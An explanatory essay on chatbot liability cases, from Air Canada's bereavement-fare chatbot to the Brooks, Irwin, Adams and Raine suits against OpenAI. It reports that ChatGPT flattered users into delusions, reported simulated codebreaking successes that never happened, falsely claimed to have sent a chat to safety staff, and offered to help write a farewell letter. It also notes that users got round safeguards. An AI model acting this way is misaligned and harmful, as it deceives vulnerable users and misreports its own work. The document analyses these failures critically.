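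Jake Moffatt lost money because he relied on a chatbot's answer. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, he went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, he could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused to give him the reduced fare.

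He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. It ruled in his favour in February 2024. The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

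Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It said that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

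The airline also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link. But it did not explain why he should have trusted the linked page more than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt could reasonably rely on the chatbot because the airline had put it on its own site to answer questions about its fares, so the tribunal did not need to decide whether chatbots in general are trustworthy.

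The wrong answer may have come from an old-fashioned script, although the decision is often cited as a ruling on modern AI. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its software worked. The decision also does not bind other courts, and a better-prepared company might have offered evidence of testing or pointed to a clear warning.

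### Walters v. OpenAI

OpenAI did have such evidence when Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued it for defamation. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint that he pasted in. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT first responded that it couldn't open links, but when he tried again it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, of embezzlement.

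A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. Defamation requires words that a reasonable reader would take as a statement of fact, and the court decided that ChatGPT's words did not meet that test, given what Riehl knew and had just read. OpenAI warned its users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Riehl had read in ChatGPT's replies that it could not open the link and that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. He also knew from experience that it sometimes made things up. He established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

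The court rejected the claim on two other grounds, either of which was enough. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, since he had no evidence that it had been less careful than a reasonable company. As a public figure, he also had to show that it knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored that risk, and he had no evidence of that either. The other ground was his admission that he had suffered no actual loss. The warnings helped OpenAI on the earlier ground and on the issue of care, but it could have won without them.

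| | Moffatt | Walters |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | The user | Someone the answer was about |
| Subject of the answer | The company's own fares | A lawsuit unconnected with the company |
| Did the user believe it? | Yes, and bought tickets | No, after checking |
| Warnings | A link to the correct policy | General warnings, and specific ones in the chat |
| Evidence of care | The tribunal found too little care | OpenAI showed efforts to reduce errors |
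| Proven loss | C$650.88 | None |

The two claims had different legal tests, so some of these facts mattered more in one case than in the other. Moffatt had to show that his own trust was reasonable and had cost him money. Walters's claim depended on whether someone else would reasonably take the accusation as fact, so Riehl's scepticism counted against Walters. If Riehl had believed the accusation and printed it, Walters might have had a real loss to prove, but he would still have had to show that OpenAI was at fault.

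A warning might have changed Moffatt's case, but probably less than one would expect. If Air Canada's site had said "this chatbot can make mistakes", the airline could have argued that he should have checked. But it would also have had to explain why it was using an unreliable source to tell customers what they would pay. OpenAI had less to explain, because nobody would expect it to be an authority on a gun-rights group's lawsuit.

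Ruth's case falls between these two. Like Moffatt, she was a user who acted on what she read on the website of a company she had reason to trust, but unlike him, she had a written warning in front of her and a sister telling her to see a doctor.

### Winters and the disappearing disclaimers

Scott Winters, the Florida pastor who sued OpenAI over his embolism, has a stronger answer to the argument that he was warned. According to the complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI*, he had seen several doctors about persistent symptoms and felt that they dismissed him before he started using ChatGPT in June 2024. In October he asked why part of his thigh kept going numb. ChatGPT suggested causes, explained when to seek medical attention, and told him it was important to consult a healthcare provider.

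According to the complaint, these reminders became rarer as the conversations grew longer and more personal. Winters uploaded X-rays and test results, and ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It advised him to rest in a recliner and suggested that his dizzy spells would be serious only after he had eight to ten more. In July 2025 he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT called it "not something dangerous". Hours later he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused it.

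If this account is right, Winters got a warning when he asked a general question but not when he was making decisions about his own treatment. That is a much better argument than that he never saw a disclaimer. OpenAI can still reply that he had read one in October and did not need to see it in every message. It can also point out that relatives urged him to get medical care. His lawyers acknowledge this in the complaint, but they blame ChatGPT for turning him against the relatives' advice.

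The complaint says that the speed and personal detail of ChatGPT's answers gave it a "veneer of trustworthiness". It puts as much emphasis on ChatGPT's appeals to Winters's faith as on its authoritative tone, and it doesn't say that he thought of ChatGPT as a logical machine. But it says that he first used ChatGPT as a research tool that seemed to put complex information together quickly and accurately, so he apparently trusted its accuracy before he became attached to it.

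### Encouraging trust and disclaiming it

The attorneys general argue that OpenAI encouraged this kind of trust in everyone. *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global*, the complaint Florida's Attorney General filed in June 2026, cites advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm, diagnose mechanical faults and create self-care plans, and social media posts that present it as a way to manage one's health. The state says none of the advertisements disclosed that ChatGPT can be wrong. The complaint also quotes Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The eight states that sued in October make a similar charge about the words "trustworthy and reliable".

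Florida is suing under its consumer-protection law, where the test is generally whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The state therefore doesn't have to prove that any particular person saw an advertisement and believed it. Winters would have difficulty proving that about himself because his embolism came before both Altman's remark about experts, in August 2025, and OpenAI's launch of its health product, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026.

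OpenAI could respond that words like "reliable" are puffery, the vague praise that courts expect consumers to discount. That defence works better for a slogan than for an advertisement that shows the product doing a specific job, but even there the state would have to show that ChatGPT does the job badly. Florida's main statistic, that about 45 percent of chatbots' answers about world events contain errors, doesn't quite show this. The international study it cites, which the BBC led in 2025, found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of answers, but many of these were problems with sources. About 20 percent of answers had major accuracy problems. The study also tested several companies' chatbots on the news, so it is weak evidence of how well the models of 2026 diagnose disease in crops or people.

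A company that has encouraged people to trust its product usually can't undo the effect with a general disclaimer. The Federal Trade Commission, whose interpretations Florida courts follow closely in such cases, has long held that fine print does not correct a misleading headline claim. In product cases, American courts generally don't let a seller disclaim liability for physical injury caused by a defect. The disclaimer under Ruth's text box would therefore not defeat a claim that the chatbot needed a filter for the symptoms of appendicitis.

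The warning's main use would be as evidence of what she knew, but it was too general to tell her much. People who picture a chatbot as a database of exact answers might think the warning means that an entry is occasionally wrong. A user who wants to check an answer may just ask the chatbot again, as Allan Brooks did about his supposed mathematical discovery.

A company can fairly object that it can't list every possible error and that people stop reading warnings that appear too often. But it could give a specific warning when the stakes are high, as ChatGPT did when Winters first asked about his thigh. Because ChatGPT could do this in October, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that such warnings were impractical by July.

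People have better reason to rely on a chatbot that is usually right, so greater accuracy would not end disputes over whether relying on it was reasonable. Most jurors would think a patient careless for trusting a chatbot that was wrong half the time, but sensible for trusting one that had answered her last fifty questions correctly. After fifty correct answers, though, she would also be less likely to notice an error in the next one.

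Which state's law the court applies may affect how much Winters's trust reduces what he can recover. He lives in Florida but sued in California, whose comparative-fault rule is more favorable to a plaintiff who is mostly to blame.

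## When a chatbot's agreement is taken for an independent check

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from Ontario, asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his mathematical discovery was real, and each time it reassured him. ChatGPT tended to agree with him, so its consistent answers were not the good evidence they would have been from an impartial source. His lawsuit raises the question of whether OpenAI should have warned him about this tendency.

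Brooks's account comes from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* of 6 November 2025 and consists of allegations, though some have outside support. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times analysed more than 3,000 pages of his chat history for an investigation that DT Next also ran as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

### From pi to codebreaking

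On 6 May 2025, after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorising 300 digits of pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. It did so correctly. When the conversation moved on to physics, Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for Hill and Freedman, thinks this is where ChatGPT moved from fairly accurate answers to flattery.

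Within hours, ChatGPT was calling Brooks's vague idea about time and numbers revolutionary. Brooks, who had not finished high school, was sceptical. At midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy," and listed people without formal degrees who had achieved great things, including Leonardo da Vinci. The idea grew into "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time.

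When Brooks wanted proof, ChatGPT reported that simulations had worked, including one that cracked the kind of encryption that protects payments. Hill and Freedman found that it had started by writing real programs, but when these made little progress it reported successes that had not happened. A week into the conversation, Brooks asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. ChatGPT denied this and cited as proof the 1024-bit encryption keys he had supposedly cracked. On 19 May he wrote that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT answered that his brother had not been there for the whole process, and that every claim had come from "testable, repeatable logic".

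Brooks now believed that he had to prevent a disaster, and he contacted the National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others. The only reply came from a mathematician at an American federal agency, who asked for proof. ChatGPT's explanation for the others' silence was that his findings were so serious. Brooks spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, an average of over 14 hours a day.

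He finally described the discovery to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas and programs for Hill and Freedman and was not persuaded either.

### Why fifty answers can count as one

An answer is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose Brooks had first given his theory a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, then shown it to mathematicians who each approve 90 percent of sound theories and 10 percent of unsound ones. Each approval would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the mathematicians' mistakes were unrelated, five approvals would multiply the odds by 9⁵, or 59,049, raising the theory's chance of being right to about 86 percent.

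Now suppose he asks a chatbot whose first answer is just as informative, but whose later answers always agree with the first. The first approval raises the chance that the theory is sound to about 9 in 10,000. The next 49 don't change it, because they would have come whether or not the theory was sound. If the first approval was just flattery, it doesn't raise the chance either.

ChatGPT is less rigid than this example, but what happened was similar. A language model calculates each reply from the whole conversation so far, and by the second week Brooks's conversation contained a lot of text that treated his theory as real. Asking again might produce different words, but the model would still be continuing the same text. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors who add to a scene. She points out that after days of supposedly world-changing mathematics, advice to take a break and get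 some sleep would have fit the scene poorly.

ChatGPT's eventual admission has the same weakness. When Brooks raised his doubts, it first defended the theory and then, after a long exchange, wrote that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight". By then the conversation included his own arguments that the theory was false, so the admission may just have been more agreement. ChatGPT also told him that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI's safety staff for review, which it had no means of doing.

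His lawyers nevertheless cite the chatbot's list of his symptoms, such as skipped meals and calls to security agencies, as a sign that OpenAI was aware of his condition. The list shows that the information was available to the model, but not that anyone at the company had read it.

### What a fresh context changes

To test whether Gemini's answer meant that Google had a better model, Hill and Freedman gave excerpts from Brooks's conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked each for the next reply. Both models went along with the story much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, for example, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

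Hill and Freedman conclude that Gemini recognised the delusion because Brooks presented the whole fantastic scenario in his first message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up with him piece by piece. This is probably right, although the test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time. It also did not compare Gemini's response with ChatGPT's response to the same summary in a new chat with no memory of Brooks. Brooks may also have sounded more doubtful when he wrote to Gemini.

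Opening a new chat does not always clear the context. ChatGPT had a memory feature, on by default, that could bring in information from earlier conversations. The table compares some checks Brooks could have tried.

| Check | What it shares with the first answer |
|---|---|
| Ask again in the same chat | The conversation and the model |
| Ask in a new chat with memory on | The model, and perhaps parts of the conversation |
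| Ask in a new chat with memory off | The model, including any tendency to agree |
| Give another company's chatbot the transcript | The conversation |
| Give another company's chatbot a neutral description | Probably much of the training text, and similar training methods |
| Try to crack a key that someone else has made | Nothing that matters |

The best check would have been for a friend to generate an encryption key, keep the secret half, and ask Brooks to recover it using his theory, because the result wouldn't have depended on anyone's opinion. Brooks lacked the expertise to see this, or to notice that ChatGPT's own demonstrations were fake.

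A long conversation does not always make a chatbot more agreeable. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) measured how five models responded to delusional beliefs as a conversation built up. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier responses, which tended to get worse with more context. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant responded to the same material with stronger safety interventions. Their responses often drew on the existing relationship with the user and took responsibility for earlier mistakes, so that the correction would not feel like a betrayal.

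That result supports the argument that a safer design is possible, particularly since one of the safer models is OpenAI's own. But OpenAI released that model months after Brooks's crisis, so he would have to show that a similar design was feasible in May 2025.

### What Brooks trusted

Brooks's lawyers mainly argue that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a flattering manner, a memory and human-like warmth to keep people talking, and that these features made it his "trusted confidant". They do not allege that he saw ChatGPT as a logical machine. On Tech Justice Law's page *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, they describe a productivity tool that became a "manipulation machine". OpenAI disputes part of this account. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research there, told Hill and Freedman that the company wants people to return regularly but not to spend hours on end in the product.

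The complaint comes closest to the belief that AI is coldly logical when it alleges that Brooks had no reason to suspect that ChatGPT would deliberately answer him incorrectly. Brooks went further when he told Hill and Freedman, "I always felt like it was right." He was describing two years of asking ChatGPT about recipes, his divorce, and whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog. He had thought of it as an enhanced search engine. Five days into the conversation about mathematics, he named it Lawrence, after the British butler his friends joked he would have when he got rich.

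The way he questioned ChatGPT also suggests a mixture of beliefs. He asked it to "be honest", so he seems to have thought it might be sparing his feelings. Yet he kept asking, so he probably expected to learn something from the answers. The most one can reasonably infer is that he thought he could get an impartial answer by asking for one, which a person could also believe about a tactful friend.

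The apparent logic of the replies probably made the flattery more persuasive. Tao points out that chatbots produce long, polished answers, often in numbered lists, that look rigorous. Praise alone might not have convinced a sceptical man that he had broken the world's encryption, but a report that his program had just done so was much harder to dismiss. ChatGPT both agreed with Brooks and invented test results that supported the agreement, and a warning about one fault would not necessarily have protected him from the other.

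### The argument for a warning

In California, a maker can be strictly liable for failing to warn of a known or knowable danger if ordinary users would not have recognised it and the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm. Brooks's lawyers claim failure to warn in both strict liability and negligence. Both claims concern psychological dependency, harmful content and the limits of ChatGPT's safety features. Neither mentions sycophancy, but each incorporates the complaint's earlier account of it.

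The claims fit his story loosely in other ways too. Some passages call Brooks "her" and refer to a lost apartment, and the final request for damages names "Plaintiff Allan Madden", so the lawyers evidently reused text from another client's complaint. An argument closer to the facts would have four premises:

1. People who ask a chatbot for an honest assessment expect an impartial one.
2. OpenAI knew, or could have known, that ChatGPT tended to agree with its users.
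3. Users could not see this tendency for themselves.
4. A warning would have changed what they did.

Brooks's remark that ChatGPT always felt right suggests that he expected it to be impartial, and Myers and Everett's participants expected a more intelligent AI to care more about being fair. But several of Seymour and colleagues' participants suspected Copilot of favouring advertisers or Microsoft. Someone alert to that kind of bias can still fail to suspect a chatbot of favouring its user, which was the danger for Brooks.

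The evidence is strongest on what OpenAI knew. Brooks asked about pi only eight days after OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so the company certainly knew that the problem could occur. OpenAI answers that it had gone back to a version with "more balanced behavior". That leaves a dispute over whether it knew, or could have known, that the restored version still agreed too readily.

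Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the Brooks chats in full. He applied OpenAI's own classifiers, which are programs that label text, to one conversation with more than 200 replies from ChatGPT. They flagged 83 percent of the replies for over-validation, 86 percent for unwavering agreement and 91 percent for affirming that the user was special.

These figures come from a single conversation, and Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations. Without figures for ordinary chats, it is also hard to know how unusual they are. But they show that OpenAI had a way to measure the problem. The company's statement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations is weaker evidence of what it knew, because it came in August 2025, three months after Brooks's crisis.

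Sycophancy is hard to detect within one conversation, because agreement looks the same whether or not the chatbot has assessed the idea. Brooks could have tested for it by presenting the theory as a stranger's, or as one he thought was wrong, and comparing the replies, but few people would think to do that.

OpenAI could respond that the flattery was obvious. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the theory from the time he woke up until he went to sleep, ChatGPT called this obsession in its "purest and most sacred form", which does not sound like a neutral assessment. His repeated requests for reality checks also show that he had doubts. But a person who doubts an answer may not realise that asking again in the same chat won't settle the doubt.

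The same requests could affect comparative fault. OpenAI might use them to argue that he knew better, while his lawyers could argue that they showed reasonable care. His lawyers' argument seems fairer if an ordinary user would have thought each answer was a new assessment.

OpenAI can also point to its general warnings, such as the fine print in every chat and the terms of use it cited against Walters, which called ChatGPT "not fully reliable" (Ballard Spahr, 2024). But Brooks needed to know that the chatbot's mistakes tended to favor what he hoped to hear, and a general warning that it can be wrong would not have told him that.

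Experiments suggest that people don't discount flattery enough. Brooks's lawyers quote one such study and credit it to OpenAI, but Myra Cheng and other university researchers conducted it. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got sycophantic responses about personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses as better and trusted the AI more. Personal conflicts may have no correct answer, so the effect could differ for a mathematical claim that someone can test. The experiments also don't show that sycophancy causes delusions.

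Dohnány and colleagues propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases may form a feedback loop. The user states a belief, the chatbot's agreement strengthens it, and the user returns with a stronger version. Their computer simulations show that such a loop is possible, but not how often it happens to people.

The complaint simply asserts that adequate warnings would have given Brooks the scepticism he needed. He was already sceptical, so a better argument is that a warning could have told him where to check his doubts. A warning shown when he asked for a reality check might have explained that ChatGPT tends to agree with its users, and that another chatbot or a qualified person would be a better judge. This might have worked, because Brooks took it seriously when Gemini disagreed with ChatGPT.

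He might also have ignored such a warning. He had not listened to his brother, and ChatGPT had given him a flattering explanation for his brother's concern. It could easily have explained away a printed notice in the same way. He also would not have learned from a warning about agreement that the successful simulations were fake. Gemini may have persuaded him because it assessed his particular claims, which no standard warning could do.

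Brooks's state of mind also matters. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disputes that cannabis played a part, and the therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The more ill his lawyers say ChatGPT made him, the more damages he may recover, but the harder it is for them to argue that a sentence on a screen would have stopped him.

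An experiment could test the general point by warning some users that a chatbot tends to agree with them and counting how many check its answers elsewhere. Testing it on people in Brooks's condition would be much harder.

### Irwin and the Adams estate

Murphy (2026), in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, grouped Brooks's suit with eleven others. Several of these, including Jacob Irwin's, also concern delusions that ChatGPT allegedly reinforced. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* in his case, Irwin had used ChatGPT as a coding tool for two years, "like having a smart colleague", before he began discussing quantum physics with it in April 2025. He came to believe that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light.

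Irwin's case has even clearer examples of flattery presented as test results. ChatGPT claimed that his paper had survived checks of its energy curves, feedback loops and relativistic paradoxes, and added, "That's not hype. That's the truth." A user who believed this would think the theory had passed a test, not that a friend liked it. But Irwin also called ChatGPT his "AI brother", and he sent it 1,460 messages over two days in May. He spent 63 days in hospital between May and August. In June a psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder, "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". This is stronger medical evidence than there is in Brooks's case. A warning might have helped Irwin in April, when he was starting to submit theories, but it would probably have meant little to him by late May.

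Another case concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report that ChatGPT affirmed his beliefs that his mother was watching him, that a printer was a surveillance device, and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. It also assured him he was not mentally ill. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and described its work on recognising distress, but did not address the merits.

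Soelberg's estate has sued OpenAI separately in federal court. Its complaint alleges sycophancy, according to the Daily Journal, and Courthouse News reports that both estates claim strict liability for failure to warn. In April 2026 a judge let the federal case continue alongside the Adams case, without deciding whether either was right. Hagens Berman, the firm representing Soelberg's estate, says his mental health had been declining since 2018 and he was "more than ready to believe" what ChatGPT wrote. That makes the chatbot's agreement more dangerous, but it also makes him less likely to have heeded a warning about it.

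Adams never used ChatGPT, so nobody can say that she trusted it too much. A notice on her son's screen would not have told her what ChatGPT was writing about her. Her estate's failure-to-warn claim depends on whether a warning would have changed her son's behaviour, while its design claim concerns why ChatGPT kept agreeing with him.

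## Whether a chatbot follows programmed rules

Lawyers for the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died in April 2025, say ChatGPT went along with him because OpenAI programmed it to. Programming could mean several methods, which give a company very different degrees of control over what its chatbot writes. Jurors would need to know which method failed before they could decide whether a safer design was possible.

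### The rulebook and the terms of use

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC call OpenAI's Model Spec "the technical rulebook governing ChatGPT's behavior" and trace the company's written guidance through three versions.

| Date | Guidance on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024 | Give users space to feel heard, offer crisis resources, and do "not change or quit the conversation" |
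| February 2025 | Take extra care, do not "encourage or enable self-harm", and "never change or quit the conversation" |

The February 2025 version, which came out two months before Adam died, also removed self-harm from the list of content that ChatGPT should never produce. The lawyers argue that OpenAI gave up a clear safety rule to keep people using the product, and that ChatGPT might mention getting help but "was programmed to keep talking".

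The lawyers describe the 2022 guidance as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but it covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a boy who writes that life is meaningless isn't asking for such content. OpenAI also wrote the guidance for the reviewers who helped to train the model. They were the "you" who were to take on the task while "the Assistant" refused. The rule that the lawyers want back was an instruction to these reviewers, and no code made ChatGPT obey it.

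The lawyers also argue that Adam's chats followed the 2025 guidance exactly, because ChatGPT acknowledged his feelings, reassured him and kept the conversation going. But they quote an exchange in which it offered to help him write a farewell letter to his parents, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on encouraging self-harm. They attribute this to an "unresolvable contradiction" between that ban and the order to stay in the conversation. Crisis line volunteers regularly keep people talking without encouraging self-harm, so the two instructions were compatible. More likely, ChatGPT had learned one of them better than the other.

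OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It argued that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the filing, which lists "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" among the possible causes. OpenAI's terms forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and the company says Adam did, according to aggregoctt's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was "programmed to act",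 Carrier Management (2025) reported.

Adam's family and OpenAI both talk as if ChatGPT had fixed rules. The family thinks OpenAI removed one, while OpenAI thinks Adam evaded one. But OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) describes the company's safeguards mainly as training ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards support. This training doesn't create a fixed rule to evade, so someone who words a question differently, for whatever reason, may get a different answer.

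The misuse argument has another weakness. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec gives self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model might cause by doing what a user asks. As Bernard and Hendrix note, the complaints from the eight states suing OpenAI also fault the company because users can easily get round some of its guardrails. Adam's conduct could still reduce what his parents recover, although jurors would have to compare him with a reasonably careful 16-year-old, not an adult.

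### Four meanings of "programmed"

A company can write a policy and use it to guide fine-tuning, as OpenAI does with the Model Spec. The policy affects the chatbot only as far as this training succeeds, and OpenAI acknowledged in the Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect it.

This weakens one of the family's arguments. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, and his parents' lawyers connect the increase to the February "reprogramming". But publishing new wording doesn't change a model, so the lawyers would have to show when OpenAI trained ChatGPT on it. They would also have to address the possibility that he was using ChatGPT more because he was getting worse.

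A chatbot can also learn a tendency, such as sycophancy, from rewards without anyone having written it down. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) for a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI "designed GPT-4o to never say no". Her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. ChatGPT encouraged him and wrote reports on Doe's supposed psychological failings, which he sent to her family and colleagues. One report gave him 96 percent for integrity and her 26 percent, which made his accusations look like measurements.

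An email from the man suggests that GPT-4o didn't always agree with him. ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken", he wrote, but it came to recognise his findings after "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input". He apparently thought his evidence had persuaded it. A fixed rule to agree would have applied from the first day, so his account fits a learned tendency to go along with the conversation so far. However, he was seriously ill, and Doe doesn't have his chat logs.

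Learned tendencies are reliable only on average. Suppose a model responds safely to 99 percent of messages about self-harm. If its responses were independent, the chance that all of its responses to 300 such messages would be safe is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. But they aren't independent, because an unsafe response becomes part of the context for the next one, so failures probably cluster in certain conversations.

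ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines' lawyers say GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a single-prompt test of self-harm instructions, but 73.5 percent on a test with several turns. The second test may also have used harder material, so length might not explain the whole drop. But OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT may refer someone to a hotline when they first mention suicide and then, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

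"Programmed" can also refer to an instruction in the context, such as the system prompt. A company can change this instruction quickly, as OpenAI did during the GPT-4o sycophancy episode, and models usually follow it. But other text in the context can weaken its effect, and a long conversation adds a lot of text. Models break explicit rules often enough that the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, counts this as a form of cheating. Text in the context can also look like a software setting when it isn't one. Some of the reports about Doe were labeled "Strict Mode", which was apparently just a phrase ChatGPT had produced.

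Only a fixed rule in the product wrapper is programming in the ordinary sense. If the code closes a chat after three flagged messages, it will do so every time. The weak point is usually the flag, which comes from a classifier. Classifiers are often trained models themselves, so they can miss a danger or find one that isn't there. In Adam's case, the classifier seems to have worked. His parents' lawyers say OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but nothing ended the chat or alerted anyone in response.

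A transcript alone can't show which of these mechanisms failed. Lawyers would need different records for each.

| Meaning of "programmed" | Evidence that would show a failure |
|---|---|
| Written policy used in training | Training examples and test results that depart from the policy |
| Tendency learned from rewards | Rates of bad answers in successive versions, and records of what the rewards favoured |
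| Instruction in the context | The system prompt from that day, and repeated runs of the same chat with and without it |
| Fixed rule in the wrapper | Logs of each flag, when the software raised it, and what the code did next |

If OpenAI's software raised the 377 flags while Adam was typing, the company had the information it needed to act. If the flags come from a later analysis of his messages, they show only that the company could have had that information.

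### Six safer designs

The Raines' original suit asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Their lawyers now mainly want the chatbot to refuse to discuss self-harm at all, as it once did.

A company can train the model to refuse, or it can put a filter in the wrapper that blocks the reply. The filter is more dependable, and it might have kept ChatGPT from giving Adam information about methods. But it would also block replies to a mother worried about her son, or to someone who has not managed to tell anybody else, and a bare "I can't answer that" gives them no phone number to call. In an open letter of September 2025, clinicians cited by the family's lawyers asked that ChatGPT instead respond to suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and directing the person to someone they trust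 or to the 988 crisis line.

A narrower filter that blocked only information about methods would stop fewer helpful replies, but it would have let through most of ChatGPT's sympathetic replies to Adam. Filters can also only block what they recognise. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and no sensible filter would block those words.

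The wrapper also ends risky conversations. After a set number of flags, it closes the chat and leaves a crisis number on the screen. This helps because safeguards weaken over many messages, and a new chat starts without the old text if memory is off. But a person in crisis may feel abandoned, which is presumably why OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT should never quit. The person can also open another chat within seconds. The rule would do more good if the software offered to connect them to a human counsellor as it closed the chat.

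Age checks would let a company apply stricter rules to children, though they would not have helped Doe, whose stalker was 53. OpenAI's terms already required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, but the family's lawyers say that nothing in the software enforced this. They also complain that the parental controls OpenAI added after the suit are optional, and that a Washington Post reporter got past them in minutes. Checking identity documents would be stricter, but somebody would have to handle the documents of millions of adults who use the chatbot for harmless things. Software that guesses a user's age from their behaviour avoids this, but it will misjudge some adults and some children.

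Limiting memory would keep intimate details and earlier delusions out of later chats. But users would have to repeat useful facts, such as an allergy, and danger could be harder to detect. The Raines' lawyers criticise OpenAI both for storing personal details that made ChatGPT seem like a confidant and for ignoring the accumulated evidence that Adam was suicidal. Both criticisms could be right, because the software around the model could keep a record of safety flags without feeding personal details back to the model. The company would then have a file on which users had been suicidal, and many of them would hate that.

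Alerting a person has the worst problem with false alarms. Suppose that in a given week 100 of every 100,000 teenagers who use a chatbot are in serious danger. A classifier that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would send 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.2 percent, it would send about 200 false alerts. A company could reduce false alarms by waiting for many flags before alerting anyone. Adam's 377 flags would probably have passed any reasonable threshold, but waiting would also delay the alert. Some teenagers would stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew their parents might hear about it, and some of them are in danger from a parent.

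A human reviewer can dismiss real alarms as well as false ones. In August 2025 OpenAI shut the account of Doe's stalker for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account the next day with an apology. According to Doe, an automated system had flagged him and a person restored the account. She reported him in November. OpenAI's support staff called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she alleges that nobody followed it up. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included making bomb threats.

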